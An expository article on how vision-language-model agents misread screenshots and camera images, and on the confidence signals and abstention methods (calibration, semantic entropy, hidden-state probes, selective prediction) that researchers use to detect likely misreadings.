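# Perceptual uncertainty and abstention in agents built on vision-language models

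## What can an agent misread, and how is its doubt measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. When a program turns that text into mouse clicks, keystrokes or robot movements, the model and the program together form an agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft offer models that operate computers from screenshots, and robotics researchers build similar systems that use camera images.

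Each action an agent takes depends on its reading of an image, which may be wrong. A misreading is an error about what the image shows, such as reading a 3 as an 8 or treating a greyed-out button as active. Perceptual uncertainty is doubt about that reading. Abstention means withholding an answer or action, whether by declining, asking or handing the task over. Researchers study whether some signal indicates a probable misreading, and whether the agent then does anything better than continue.

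### From image to action

A computer-use agent works in a loop, which Microsoft's developer guide *computer use* describes. A program sends the model a task, often with a screenshot, and the model replies with a suggested action, which can be a click at given coordinates or a request for a new screenshot. The program performs the action, captures the screen again and sends the new image back. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* offers the model 17 operations, including zooming, and the model often requests several in one turn. Under OpenAI's *Computer use*, the program returns a new screenshot after a whole batch of actions, so the model chooses the later actions in a batch without seeing the effects of the earlier ones.

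The model divides a screenshot into a grid of square patches and converts each patch into one visual token, the unit it processes. Providers cap the number of tokens per image and shrink any screenshot that would exceed the cap. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these caps by sending test images of increasing size. The cap was 10,000 tokens of 32×32 pixels each (10.24 megapixels) for GPT-5.5 and 1,024 tokens of 42×42 pixels each (1.81 megapixels) for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

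For example, a 24-pixel icon on a 4K screen (3840×2160 pixels, about 8.3 megapixels) spans three quarters of a patch in GPT-5.5, which receives the screenshot at full resolution. The DeepSeek endpoint shrinks the screenshot to 47% of its width. The icon is then 11 pixels across and spans about a quarter of a patch, so the token for that patch mostly describes the icon's surroundings.

Across eight models, Fu and colleagues found that direct clicks hit 7% of targets smaller than half a patch, compared with about 60% of targets of one patch or more. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the models rather than target size, because the endpoints that shrink images most also served some of the weakest models. The results for GPT-6.1-Sol isolate the effect of size better. It hit 96 of 100 targets in professional software but missed the 23×23-pixel "Chip planner" icon in all three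 attempts. When the researchers enlarged the screenshot by 50%, it hit the icon all three times.

Finally, the model turns a description such as "the Save button" into coordinates, a step researchers call grounding. The program must then convert those coordinates to positions on the real screen, and conversion errors can look like perception errors. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the service shrinks oversized screenshots without notice, and that after a developer resizes a screenshot, the model's coordinates refer to the resized version. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) reports that three commercial services returned click coordinates for a shrunken image, which put the clicks in the wrong place on the original screen. Multiplying the coordinates by the right scale factor fixes this without changing the model. The reply format also affects accuracy.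 Fu and colleagues found that one model hit 82 of 100 targets when it answered in pixels and 3 of 100 when it answered through a tool call.

Robots follow a similar process but output movements. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy, the function that selects actions. It takes camera images, the sensed state of the robot's body and a written instruction, and returns a chunk of continuous movements covering the next several time steps. Until the next chunk arrives, the robot moves based on an old image.

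Agents can misread targets for reasons other than small size. Icons are harder than text, even for strong models. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B hit 82.4% of text targets but 50.2% of icons on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software. Models can also miss text when the image is shrunk enough. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B received each screenshot at about 0.65 megapixels and hit 10.6% of text targets without help, compared with 85.5% when using their procedure for cropping and enlarging the screen. The procedure also supplied labels from separate text-recognition software, so resolution does not account for the whole gain.

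Agents can confuse look-alike controls at any resolution. Even with an enlarged view, GPT-6.1-Sol sometimes chose a near-identical neighbour of the target, in one case the original file instead of its copy. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent entering a formula in the "Total Hours" column of a spreadsheet when the task concerned "Total Earned".

In other cases the evidence is not in the image. A dialog may cover a price, or a list may continue below the edge of the screen. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 19 agents on simulated phone apps in *AppSim-Bench*. One task asked for the combined price of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. No agent gave the correct total, and every total they reported was too low. The agents apparently stopped before the end of the list, and may have correctly read every price they saw.

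A frame can also go stale. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which this costs an agent its click:

- The evidence vanishes before any screenshot captures it.
- The agent uses an old frame although a newer one is available.
- The screen changes after the agent has committed to the click.
- The click arrives after the deadline.

In one of their tasks, the agent had to click a moving balloon. It picked the right spot for the frame it had received, but the click landed 84 pixels away from the balloon. Updating the target position just before the click raised success from 0% to 100% without changing the model's response time. These tasks are designed to expose timing faults, so the size of the gain does not generalize to ordinary office work. They do show that any confidence score computed from a single frame can be high, and correct about that frame, even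 when the click misses.

### Misreading, faulty reasoning and ambiguous instructions

Suppose a shop's website lists three open orders, priced £13.50, £18.20 and £31.00, each with a "Cancel" button beside a "Track" button. The instruction is "Cancel the cheapest order."

A user might ask an agent to cancel the cheapest of three orders, which costs £13.50. If the agent reads that price as £43.50 and cancels the £18.20 order, it has misread the screen. If it reads all three prices correctly and still cancels the £18.20 order, it has reasoned badly. If two of the orders cost £13.50, the instruction fits both, and better perception or reasoning won't settle which one the user meant.

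To separate these cases, a tester can give the agent the true contents of the page as text. If the error disappears, the agent had misread the page. If the error remains, and a careful person with the same text would have known what to do, the agent's reasoning was at fault. If that person would have had to ask, the instruction was ambiguous.

Clicks that land just off target are a borderline case, as when the agent picks the right order but its click lands on "Track". In *OSReward* (2026), a project on judging computer-use agents, annotators class inaccurate coordinates as action errors and reserve perception errors for invented interface elements, overlooked cues and misread text. Choi and colleagues likewise separate grounding errors from misunderstandings of the screen. But a button's position is also a fact about the image, so doubt about it is perceptual doubt.

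*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, separates instructions that allow several reasonable interpretations from instructions that leave out a key requirement. Accurate perception helps with neither. When Liu and colleagues replaced each instruction with a generic request to click the correct element, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. Two agents that could not ask the user questions completed none of the ambiguous phone tasks in *AmbiBench* (2026). *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that work from first-person video frames, distinguishes perception errors from failures of intent in a way that an auditor can check. An agent makes a perception error when it acts on attributes that contradict frames it has already received, and a failure of intent when it commits to a reference that the user has not yet resolved.

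Estimates of how many failures are misreadings differ widely. Choi and colleagues found misunderstandings of the visible screen in 73.1% of cases on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. Feng and colleagues examined 1,287 steps from failed numerical tasks in a shopping app, run with three larger models, and found one misread value.

The two counts measure different things. Choi and colleagues used a language model to label whole tasks, allowed several labels per task, and included mistakes such as believing that a menu is open. Feng and colleagues compared the values the agent had read with the values on the screen, step by step and by hand. They rejected a model judge because, they argued, a model prone to misreading cannot reliably decide whether another model misread. Their result shows that not every failure on a screen comes from misreading. It is the more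 reliable of the two for large printed numbers on a phone, since they chose the app that was densest in numbers, but it has little bearing on small icons or the state of a crowded desktop.

A model can answer wrongly because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly, and a single confidence score does not separate the two. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) makes this objection and trains models to report separate confidences for seeing and for reasoning. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) makes a similar distinction using an external scoring model, which gives one rating for whether the answering model looked at the right part of the image and another for whether the answer follows from what it found there.

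### Doubt that a better view can remove

Statistics has a standard division of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the toss of a fair coin as its example, where no further information improves on a forecast of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. For a robot action *a* and model parameters *θ*, the division reads:

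Var(*a*) = E[Var(*a* | *θ*)] + Var(E[*a* | *θ*])

Given many models that all fit the training data, the first term is the spread of actions within each model, averaged over the models. It represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is how much the models' average actions differ, and it represents epistemic uncertainty.

The classical division between uncertainty that more training can reduce and uncertainty that it cannot fits a screen agent only loosely. More training might teach a model to recognise an unfamiliar icon, but it cannot restore detail lost when the image was shrunk, though zooming in can. An agent that can take another image can therefore easily resolve doubt that a model limited to one image cannot. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites formal work in which the boundary between the two kinds likewise depends on how the modeller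 sets up the problem. *Position* (2025), a critique of the classical division as applied to language-model agents, adds "underspecification" uncertainty, which the agent can reduce by interacting with the user.

In practice, then, an agent needs to know which available step would reduce its doubt. Liu and colleagues estimated how much a closer view helps by cropping screenshots around the target's known location, so that every crop contained it. Suitable crops corrected 24.1% of the errors that models made on the full screen and turned 1.3% of the correct clicks into errors. Crops that were too tight did harm because they cut away context. The estimate is generous, since an agent in use does not know where the target is, and even so about three quarters of the errors remained.

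Six responses are open to an agent in doubt:

- It can act anyway, which is reasonable when a mistake is cheap to undo.
- It can zoom, if the detail exists on the screen but not in the image it received.
- It can capture the screen again, if the page was still loading or something has moved.
- It can ask the user, which suits an instruction with two readings better than a blurred digit.
- It can hand the step over to a person or to another system.
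- It can decline, which is the only right response when the requested control does not exist.

The last three count as abstention. Agents get no credit for abstaining in many accuracy figures. For example, OSWorld-G, a benchmark of desktop clicks, contains 54 instructions with no matching target on the screen, and Fu and colleagues excluded these instructions when computing their scores.

### Measuring confidence

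To choose between these responses, an agent needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. A confidence score is a number meant to be higher when an answer or click is more likely to be correct. Researchers evaluate such a score by collecting many examples of it and comparing them with the outcomes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) do this for single clicks, counting a click as correct if it falls inside the target's box. This rule is clear but coarse, because it treats a click one pixel outside the box and a click on "Delete" as equal misses.

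The table uses five clicks to show how the measures work. Its two right-hand columns give the results if the agent acts only on clicks with at least that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Outcome | Squared gap | Share acted on | Misses among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | hit | 0.01 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.9 | miss | 0.81 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.8 | hit | 0.04 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.6 | hit | 0.16 | 80% | 25% |
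| 0.3 | miss | 0.09 | 100% | 40% |

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Here three of the five clicks hit, an accuracy of 60%, while the mean confidence is 0.70, so the scores are 10 points too high on average. Overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others in that average, so researchers usually group answers by similar confidence, take the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size, to get the expected calibration error (ECE). The five clicks have an ECE of 0.34 with one group for each distinct confidence value and 0.10 with a single group. Five clicks are far too few for this measure, and even on large samples the ECE depends on how the answers are grouped.

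Discrimination is the ability to score correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. All three correct answers score above the wrong answer at 0.3, which earns three points. Against the wrong answer at 0.9, the correct answer at 0.9 ties for half a point and the other two lose. The AUROC is 3.5 out of 6, or about 0.58, which is little better than guessing.

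Selective prediction means acting only when the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and the error rate among accepted cases (many papers call it risk) is the share of those actions that fail. A threshold of 0.6 gives 80% coverage and 25% error, compared with 40% error when the agent always acts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the error to 50%, because the agent makes only two clicks and one of them misses. No click scored higher than that miss, so any threshold that
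accepts at least one click also accepts the miss.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0. Lower is better. The five squared gaps add up to 1.11, of which the confident miss contributes 0.81, so the score is 0.222. Reporting the average accuracy of 0.6 for every click would score 0.24, so the five confidences are barely more informative than that average.

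A score can rank well and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the three hits had confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the two misses 0.96 and 0.95. Every hit outranks every miss, so AUROC is 1, and abstaining below 0.97 removes both errors. But mean confidence is 0.97 while accuracy is 60%, and the Brier score rises to 0.365. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 matches the overall accuracy exactly, but AUROC is then 0.5 and no threshold can separate the misses from the hits.

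A model's confidence can match its average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse also happens. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B had an ECE of 0.025 on CLEVR, a test about simple geometric scenes, but its AUROC was 0.517, close to chance. It answered 92% of the questions correctly, so reporting about 92% confidence every time would give a similar result. On MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with images, the strongest competing method had an AUROC of 0.814 but an ECE of 0.207.

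Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Before deployment, a developer can set aside labelled examples, called a calibration set, and use them to fit a rising curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. The curve never reverses the order of two scores, so it cannot fix poor ranking. The correction can also leave calibration poor. Kumar and colleagues applied it to scores computed from models' internal activations, which often separated wrong clicks from correct ones well, but ECE still exceeded 0.40 for several combinations of model and score on OSWorld-G.

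The right measure depends on the use. Picking a threshold from labelled examples requires only scores that tend to rank correct answers above wrong ones, but weighing the harm of a wrong click against the inconvenience of asking the user a question requires a probability that matches how often the agent is right. For deployment, the most direct measure is coverage at a fixed error rate, meaning the share of questions the system can answer while keeping errors among those answers within a set limit. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report that OpenAI's o3 model, with a zoom tool, answered 85.9% of the questions correctly on V* Bench, a test of fine detail in large photographs. If no more than 5% of the accepted answers may be wrong, the system can answer 23.1% of the questions using their scoring method, and none using a scoring model trained only on whether answers were correct.

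AUROC alone would not show such differences, because it does not measure how many errors there are to catch. Kumar and colleagues' best AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was higher on ScreenSpot-Pro (0.883), where only 27.4% of the model's clicks hit the target, than on ScreenSpot-v2 (0.817), where 88.3% did.

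## Which signals show that a model has probably misread an image?

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) sorts methods for scoring a model's confidence by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the model's answers. Grey-box methods use token probabilities, which the model assigns to the words it produces. White-box methods use hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer. Commercial services generally withhold hidden states, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach point out that token probabilities are often missing too.

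Most research on these signals studies hallucination, meaning text that does not match the image. The term includes misreadings, but also objects that a model adds to a description because they usually appear in such scenes. Nearly all the evidence below comes from captions and questions about photographs, but Kumar and colleagues have tried several of the same signals on screen clicks.

### Token probabilities

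A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead, which gives a length-normalised score. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the length-normalised score is 0.6. Another option is token entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the vocabulary, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

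Scores based on token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but they are weak signals. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) tested one such score, token entropy, on four sets of image questions. Averaged over seven open models, its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.65.

The probabilities a model assigns to its words are an imperfect signal of misreading, partly because they depend on wording as well as content. If "sofa" and "couch" are both right, the model may split the probability between them. Probabilities also tend to rise as a sentence proceeds. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that a man "is looking up". The claim depends on the word "up", but that word's probability may be high whether or not the picture supports it.

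### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also put the same question to the model several times. If the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, an uncertain model will give varying answers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced for text models in 2023, measures this variation in meaning. A second model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "sofa" and "couch" count as one. If group *k* has probability *p*ₖ, the score is

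*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The original version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) also describes a discrete version for black-box models, which needs only the number of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers mean "pouch" and three mean "bag", the entropy is 0.61 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean "pouch", it is zero.

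Semantic entropy requires extra answers, which take time to generate. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, answering and scoring a question took 4.69 seconds with semantic entropy and 1.01 seconds with token entropy. Semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.627 to 0.664 on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, but did not improve it on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. Mushtaq and colleagues found semantic entropy worse than length-normalised probability on VizWiz for all four models they tried. With LLaVA-7B, the AUROC was 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.72 for length-normalised probability. Repeated sampling may therefore add little when the difficulty lies in the photograph.

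### When language habits override the picture

A model can misread an image and still give a fluent answer with high token probabilities. Hoche and colleagues give the example of a picture of a blue orange. A model asked for the fruit's colour may confidently answer "orange" because that answer is so common in its training text.

When a model confidently misreads an image, repeated samples will usually repeat the error. Sampling only randomises the choice of words, so every sample starts from the same internal representation of the picture. If the model gives the wrong answer "orange" a probability of 0.99, all ten of ten samples will be "orange" about 90% of the time.

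Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, demonstrated the problem on VILP, a set of 900 questions, two thirds of which have a picture that contradicts the answer the wording suggests. For questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, they estimated how definite the model's representation of each picture was by converting the vectors for the image patches into probabilities over words. Semantic entropy was high when the representation was vague but stayed low when it was definite, even though the answer was wrong. On VILP as a whole, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.535, close to guessing.

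### Changing the image or the question

Ta and colleagues therefore vary the picture. Their method makes ten copies of the image with mild random noise, asks the same question about each copy and groups the answers by meaning. The uncertainty score is

*u* = Σ *w*ₖ *w*ₗ *d*(*k*, *l*), summed over all *k* ≠ *l*

Here *w*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, and *d*(*k*, *l*) is the distance in meaning between the most typical answers of two groups. Seven answers of "pouch" and three of "bag" give 0.42 times the distance between the two words. The method works on closed models, but it requires ten extra answers per question.

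The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three datasets. A-OKVQA contains questions about photographs that require common sense to answer, and VLM-are-biased contains pictures that tend to elicit a memorised answer.

| Signal | A-OKVQA | VILP | VLM-are-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.625 | 0.507 | 0.537 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.535 | 0.728 |
| Agreement across reworded questions | 0.731 | 0.515 | 0.697 |
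| Noisy copies of the image | 0.783 | 0.650 | 0.826 |

Most of the improvement on A-OKVQA comes from the noise rather than the new formula, since adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy already raises its AUROC to 0.761. The benefit also varies by model. With Gemma3 on VILP, the method scored 0.665, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy. Even the better result for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.650, would let many confident misreadings pass any useful threshold.

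It is also unclear how far the method measures doubt about the relevant part of the picture. Adding noise only to the objects named in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.791, and adding it everywhere else gave 0.752, which is not much lower. Some of the signal therefore probably reflects how easily noise anywhere in the image changes the answer.

Rewording the question is a popular alternative, and some methods change both the wording and the image. To see which change matters more, Ta and colleagues combined several wordings with several noisy versions of the image and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, the most common wording in a group supplied 54% of its answers on average, and the most common version of the image supplied 39%. The answers varied more with the wording than with the image, so a method that changes both will mostly measure sensitivity to phrasing.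 This comparison depends on how strong the noise is, and the researchers deliberately kept it low.

A more drastic test removes the image. Hoche and colleagues compare the probabilities for each token with and without the image, and combine the difference with the token's attention to the image. Tokens that depend more on the image then get more weight in the answer's average entropy. This raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.684 on radiology questions and by two to three points on the other three datasets, at 1.37 seconds per answer. It does not solve the problem of the blue orange, because a weighted average of entropies is low whenever all the entropies are low, whatever the weights.

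### Attention patterns

Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Only someone who can run the model has access to them, but reading them adds little computation. One common score adds up the attention from a word to the image patches, on the theory that a model relies less on the image when it invents an object. Other scores measure how that attention is distributed. According to *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026), attention is concentrated on the relevant patches when a word names a real object and scattered over unrelated patches when the object is invented. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.766 for a score of this type on captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.749 for the best competing method.

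These results look less impressive beside a very simple baseline. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, after they have described the obvious ones. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only a word's position in the caption. Its average AUROC over six models was 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best attention score.

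The researchers then checked whether the attention scores reflected where an object's name appeared in the caption. They deleted the sentences before the name, which moves it forward, and compared the result with replacing those sentences with uninformative text. For two attention scores, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change. Both scores also worked almost as well for LLaVA-1.5-13B when a blank grey image replaced the photograph. When the prompt asked the model to describe the smallest objects first, their performance fell to near chance. An agent that outputs a short answer or a pair of coordinates produces no long caption, so the scores' results on captions are poor evidence that they would work for such an agent.

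Chen and colleagues also kept each caption, replaced the image with a grey one and checked whether the model still predicted the invented object. If it did, they attributed the error to language. White-box methods were clearly better than token probabilities at detecting these language errors, but had no general advantage on errors that depended on the image, which are the closest to misreadings.

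Signals can still complement one another. A classifier that combined word position with seven detection scores reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 0.83 for position alone. Adding token probabilities improved the classifier even when it already used all the white-box scores.

### Probes and density estimates on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on examples labelled right or wrong to predict errors from a model's hidden states. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, trained probes for eight open models on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Their probes use the hidden states from before the model starts its answer, so a system could decline without generating an answer. The probe itself takes 10 to 15 milliseconds.

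The probe's performance depends heavily on where in the model it reads. Its average AUROC was 0.87 at the last token of the question, where the model has combined the image and the text, but 0.69 on the output of the vision encoder, which has not yet processed the question. The best layer also differed between models, so a developer has to search for it for each model. The probe did well on questions about text in images (0.855) but worse than chance on questions about time and video (0.456).

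Those averages probably overstate how well a probe would work in deployment. The training and validation questions came from the same six benchmarks, and two thirds were yes-or-no. A probe can do well on such a mixture partly by learning which types of question the model gets wrong.

Mushtaq and colleagues provide some evidence of how much trained scores depend on their data. Their method gives a small network the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the hidden states. On VizWiz, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 for LLaVA-7B, compared with 0.86 for a simpler probe on hidden states and 0.72 for the length-normalised probability. Hidden states therefore helped a lot on poor photographs. But on A-OKVQA with the larger LLaVA-13B, the method needed about 2,000 labelled examples to match the length-normalised probability and about 6,000 to beat the best existing methods. AUROC fell as the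 researchers mixed in questions from another dataset.

Density estimates don't need labelled examples of errors. They model what hidden states normally look like, and unusual states are treated as suspect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of text models, describes the simplest version, which fits a single bell-shaped distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*. The squared Mahalanobis distance, (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*), then measures how unusual a state *h* is. *Anatomy of a Lie* (2026) applies the idea to VLMs with a mixture of such distributions, because recognising an object and comparing two objects may produce different but equally normal states. The mixture is fitted only to cases with correct answers, so someone must still know which answers are correct.

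This approach detects unusual cases, which are not always errors. It may flag a correct answer about a strange picture and miss the mistake when a model calls the blue orange "orange".

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In self-evaluation, a program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. This takes one more call to the model and access to token probabilities. (A model can also state a number, which works even without that access.)

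Self-evaluation rarely justified the extra call in tests by Mushtaq and colleagues. Across four models and two datasets, it had a lower AUROC than length-normalised probability in seven of eight comparisons. For LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, self-evaluation scored 0.63 and length-normalised probability scored 0.78. This is probably because the model checks its answer against the same faulty reading of the image.

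### Selective prediction on images

In 1957, C. K. Chow analysed the option of letting machines that read printed characters refuse to classify an input. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) first applied this idea to visual question answering, and measured models' coverage at fixed error rates.

The researchers' best model, CLIP-ViL, was about 70% accurate on VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. If it abstained whenever its highest answer probability was too low, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions at an error rate of 1%. They then trained a small network, the selector, to predict the accuracy of each answer from the model's representations of the image, the question and the answer. Using these predictions to decide when to abstain raised the share of questions answered to 15.6% at the same error rate. A perfect selector would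 have raised it to 65.7%.

The more accurate model did not always cover more questions. ViLBERT was 2.5 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL but covered slightly more questions at 1% error when both used their answer probabilities. The selector also had to relate the image to the question, since a version given only one of them covered almost no questions at that error rate.

Whitehead and colleagues also proposed a score for cases where a user knows how harmful a mistake would be. A correct answer earns up to one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points. With *c* = 100, CLIP-ViL lost 2,163 points per hundred questions when it always answered and gained 8 with the selector.

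In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) changed the answering model itself. They trained it with IVON, an optimiser that finds a mean and a variance for each weight instead of the usual single value. To answer a question, the system draws 64 sets of weights from these distributions, runs the model with each set and averages the resulting probabilities. Disagreement among the 64 versions approximates the epistemic uncertainty described earlier.

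The confidence score is *μ* − *σ*, the mean probability of the chosen answer minus its standard deviation. Suppose two answers both have a mean probability of 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.15. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.75, so the system abstains on the less stable answer first.

The table shows coverage for the largest model tested, BEiT-3 large. NLVR2 asks whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true.

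| Error limit | VQA v2, ordinary training | VQA v2, variational | NLVR2, ordinary training | NLVR2, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21.6% | 28.1% | 16.5% | 32.9% |
| 1% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% | 49.2% |
| 5% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 82.1% |

The gains are largest at strict error limits, but some of them can be achieved by other means. Three ordinary models averaged together covered 37.0% of VQA v2 at 1% error, practically the same as the variational model, but took three times as much training. Using only the mean weights avoids the 64 runs and still covered 35.4% of VQA v2, but it covered 31.1% of NLVR2, worse than ordinary training.

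Another test mixed in questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to defeat such models. The variational model's coverage at 1% error fell by about as many percentage points as the ordinarily trained model's, so the variational model kept its lead. The method's main limitation is that it requires training or fine-tuning the answering model, which rules out closed models. The tests also used fairly small models that choose from a fixed list of 3,129 answers.

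### Scoring the visual evidence

By contrast, SIEVES, the method of Rodriguez and Rohrbach, leaves the answering model unchanged. That model must have a zoom tool, and it returns the crops it examined along with its reasoning and answer. A separate selector, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B, takes all of this as input. It produces the two ratings mentioned earlier, for whether the model looked in the right place (localisation) and whether its answer fits what is there (coherence). It also estimates the chance that the answer is right (correctness).

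The final confidence is a weighted sum of correctness (0.6), localisation (0.3) and coherence (0.1). For training, the researchers collected answers from one open model, Pixel-Reasoner, to questions about detailed photographs and financial documents. They counted localisation as successful if the crops covered at least 75% of the marked region. Another VLM supplied the coherence labels, which matched human judgement in 92% of 200 sampled cases.

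The selector was then tested on five datasets and two closed models, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro, none of which had contributed to its training data. It uses only a model's visible output, so it needs no access to the model's internals. The table below compares SIEVES with a selector of the same size that was given the same crops but trained only on whether answers were correct. Each cell gives coverage for that selector, then for SIEVES.

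| Dataset and error limit | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, 5% | 1.4% → 9.7% | 0.0% → 23.1% | 40.7% → 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k, 1% | 0.0% → 2.3% | 1.0% → 8.0% | 4.5% → 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | 0.0% → 4.0% | 0.1% → 1.7% | 1.2% → 12.2% |
| VizWiz, 20% | 0.1% → 7.6% | 0.0% → 11.7% | 0.0% → 8.1% |
| AdVQA, 10% | 0.2% → 2.8% | 3.8% → 8.2% | 32.5% → 33.3% |

SIEVES is ahead in all fifteen cells, which is good evidence that the method transfers. Its 95.0% coverage on V* Bench is less remarkable, because Gemini-3-Pro was already 94.3% accurate there and had to drop very few answers to meet the error limit. An untrained model that judged each answer with a yes or no covered 93.5% on V* Bench but nothing on VizWiz.

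The table also shows the error limits at which the methods differ most visibly, and the gains are smaller when averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30%. For o3, average coverage rose from 61.0% to 70.8% on V* Bench and from 16.6% to 17.5% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which includes diagrams, tables and satellite images. For Pixel-Reasoner on HR-Bench-8k, average coverage fell slightly.

Making the model show its crops helps the selector even without the extra scores. On AdVQA, the selector trained only on correctness covered 15.0% of Gemini-3-Pro's answers at 10% error when the model had no zoom tool and 32.5% when it had one, although the model's accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

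These coverage figures all use the threshold that was best in hindsight, which a deployed system would not know. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore also fixed a threshold on held-out questions from the training source and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on the five new datasets. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and an abstention scored zero. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per hundred questions, and the comparison selector averaged 6.6.

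SIEVES also costs less than repeated sampling. Answering 100 questions cost $1.85, and the selector added less than one cent. Asking each question five times and measuring agreement cost $9.83. Agreement worked better on V* Bench, where it covered 59.4% of the questions at 5% error and SIEVES covered 42.6%, averaged over the answering models. On HR-Bench-8k and MME-RealWorld-Lite, at the limits in the table, agreement covered no questions. Unanimous answers all get the same top score, so no threshold can separate the wrong ones from the right ones. Weighting each of the five answers by its SIEVES score raised coverage to 69.2% on V* Bench and 17.8% on HR-Bench-8k.

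Coverage is still low on the hardest images. On VizWiz, o3 could answer fewer than one question in eight, even when up to one in five of its answers could be wrong.

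## Can an agent tell when its click will miss?

A screen agent answers with a position rather than a phrase, and the controls next to the target often do something quite different. Researchers study clicks with datasets in which each item has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the correct target. The model gets one click per item.

Two widely used sets are ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 tasks from ordinary phone, web and desktop interfaces. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks from 23 professional applications, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, on high-resolution screens with small targets. The best model tested in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, the paper that introduced the second set, hit 18.9% of the targets.

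### How a model writes a click

Many open models write each coordinate as a three-digit number on a scale from 0 to 999, whatever the size of the screen. Each digit is a separate token with its own probabilities. A click at (502, 318) therefore takes six digit tokens, plus the words and brackets around them.

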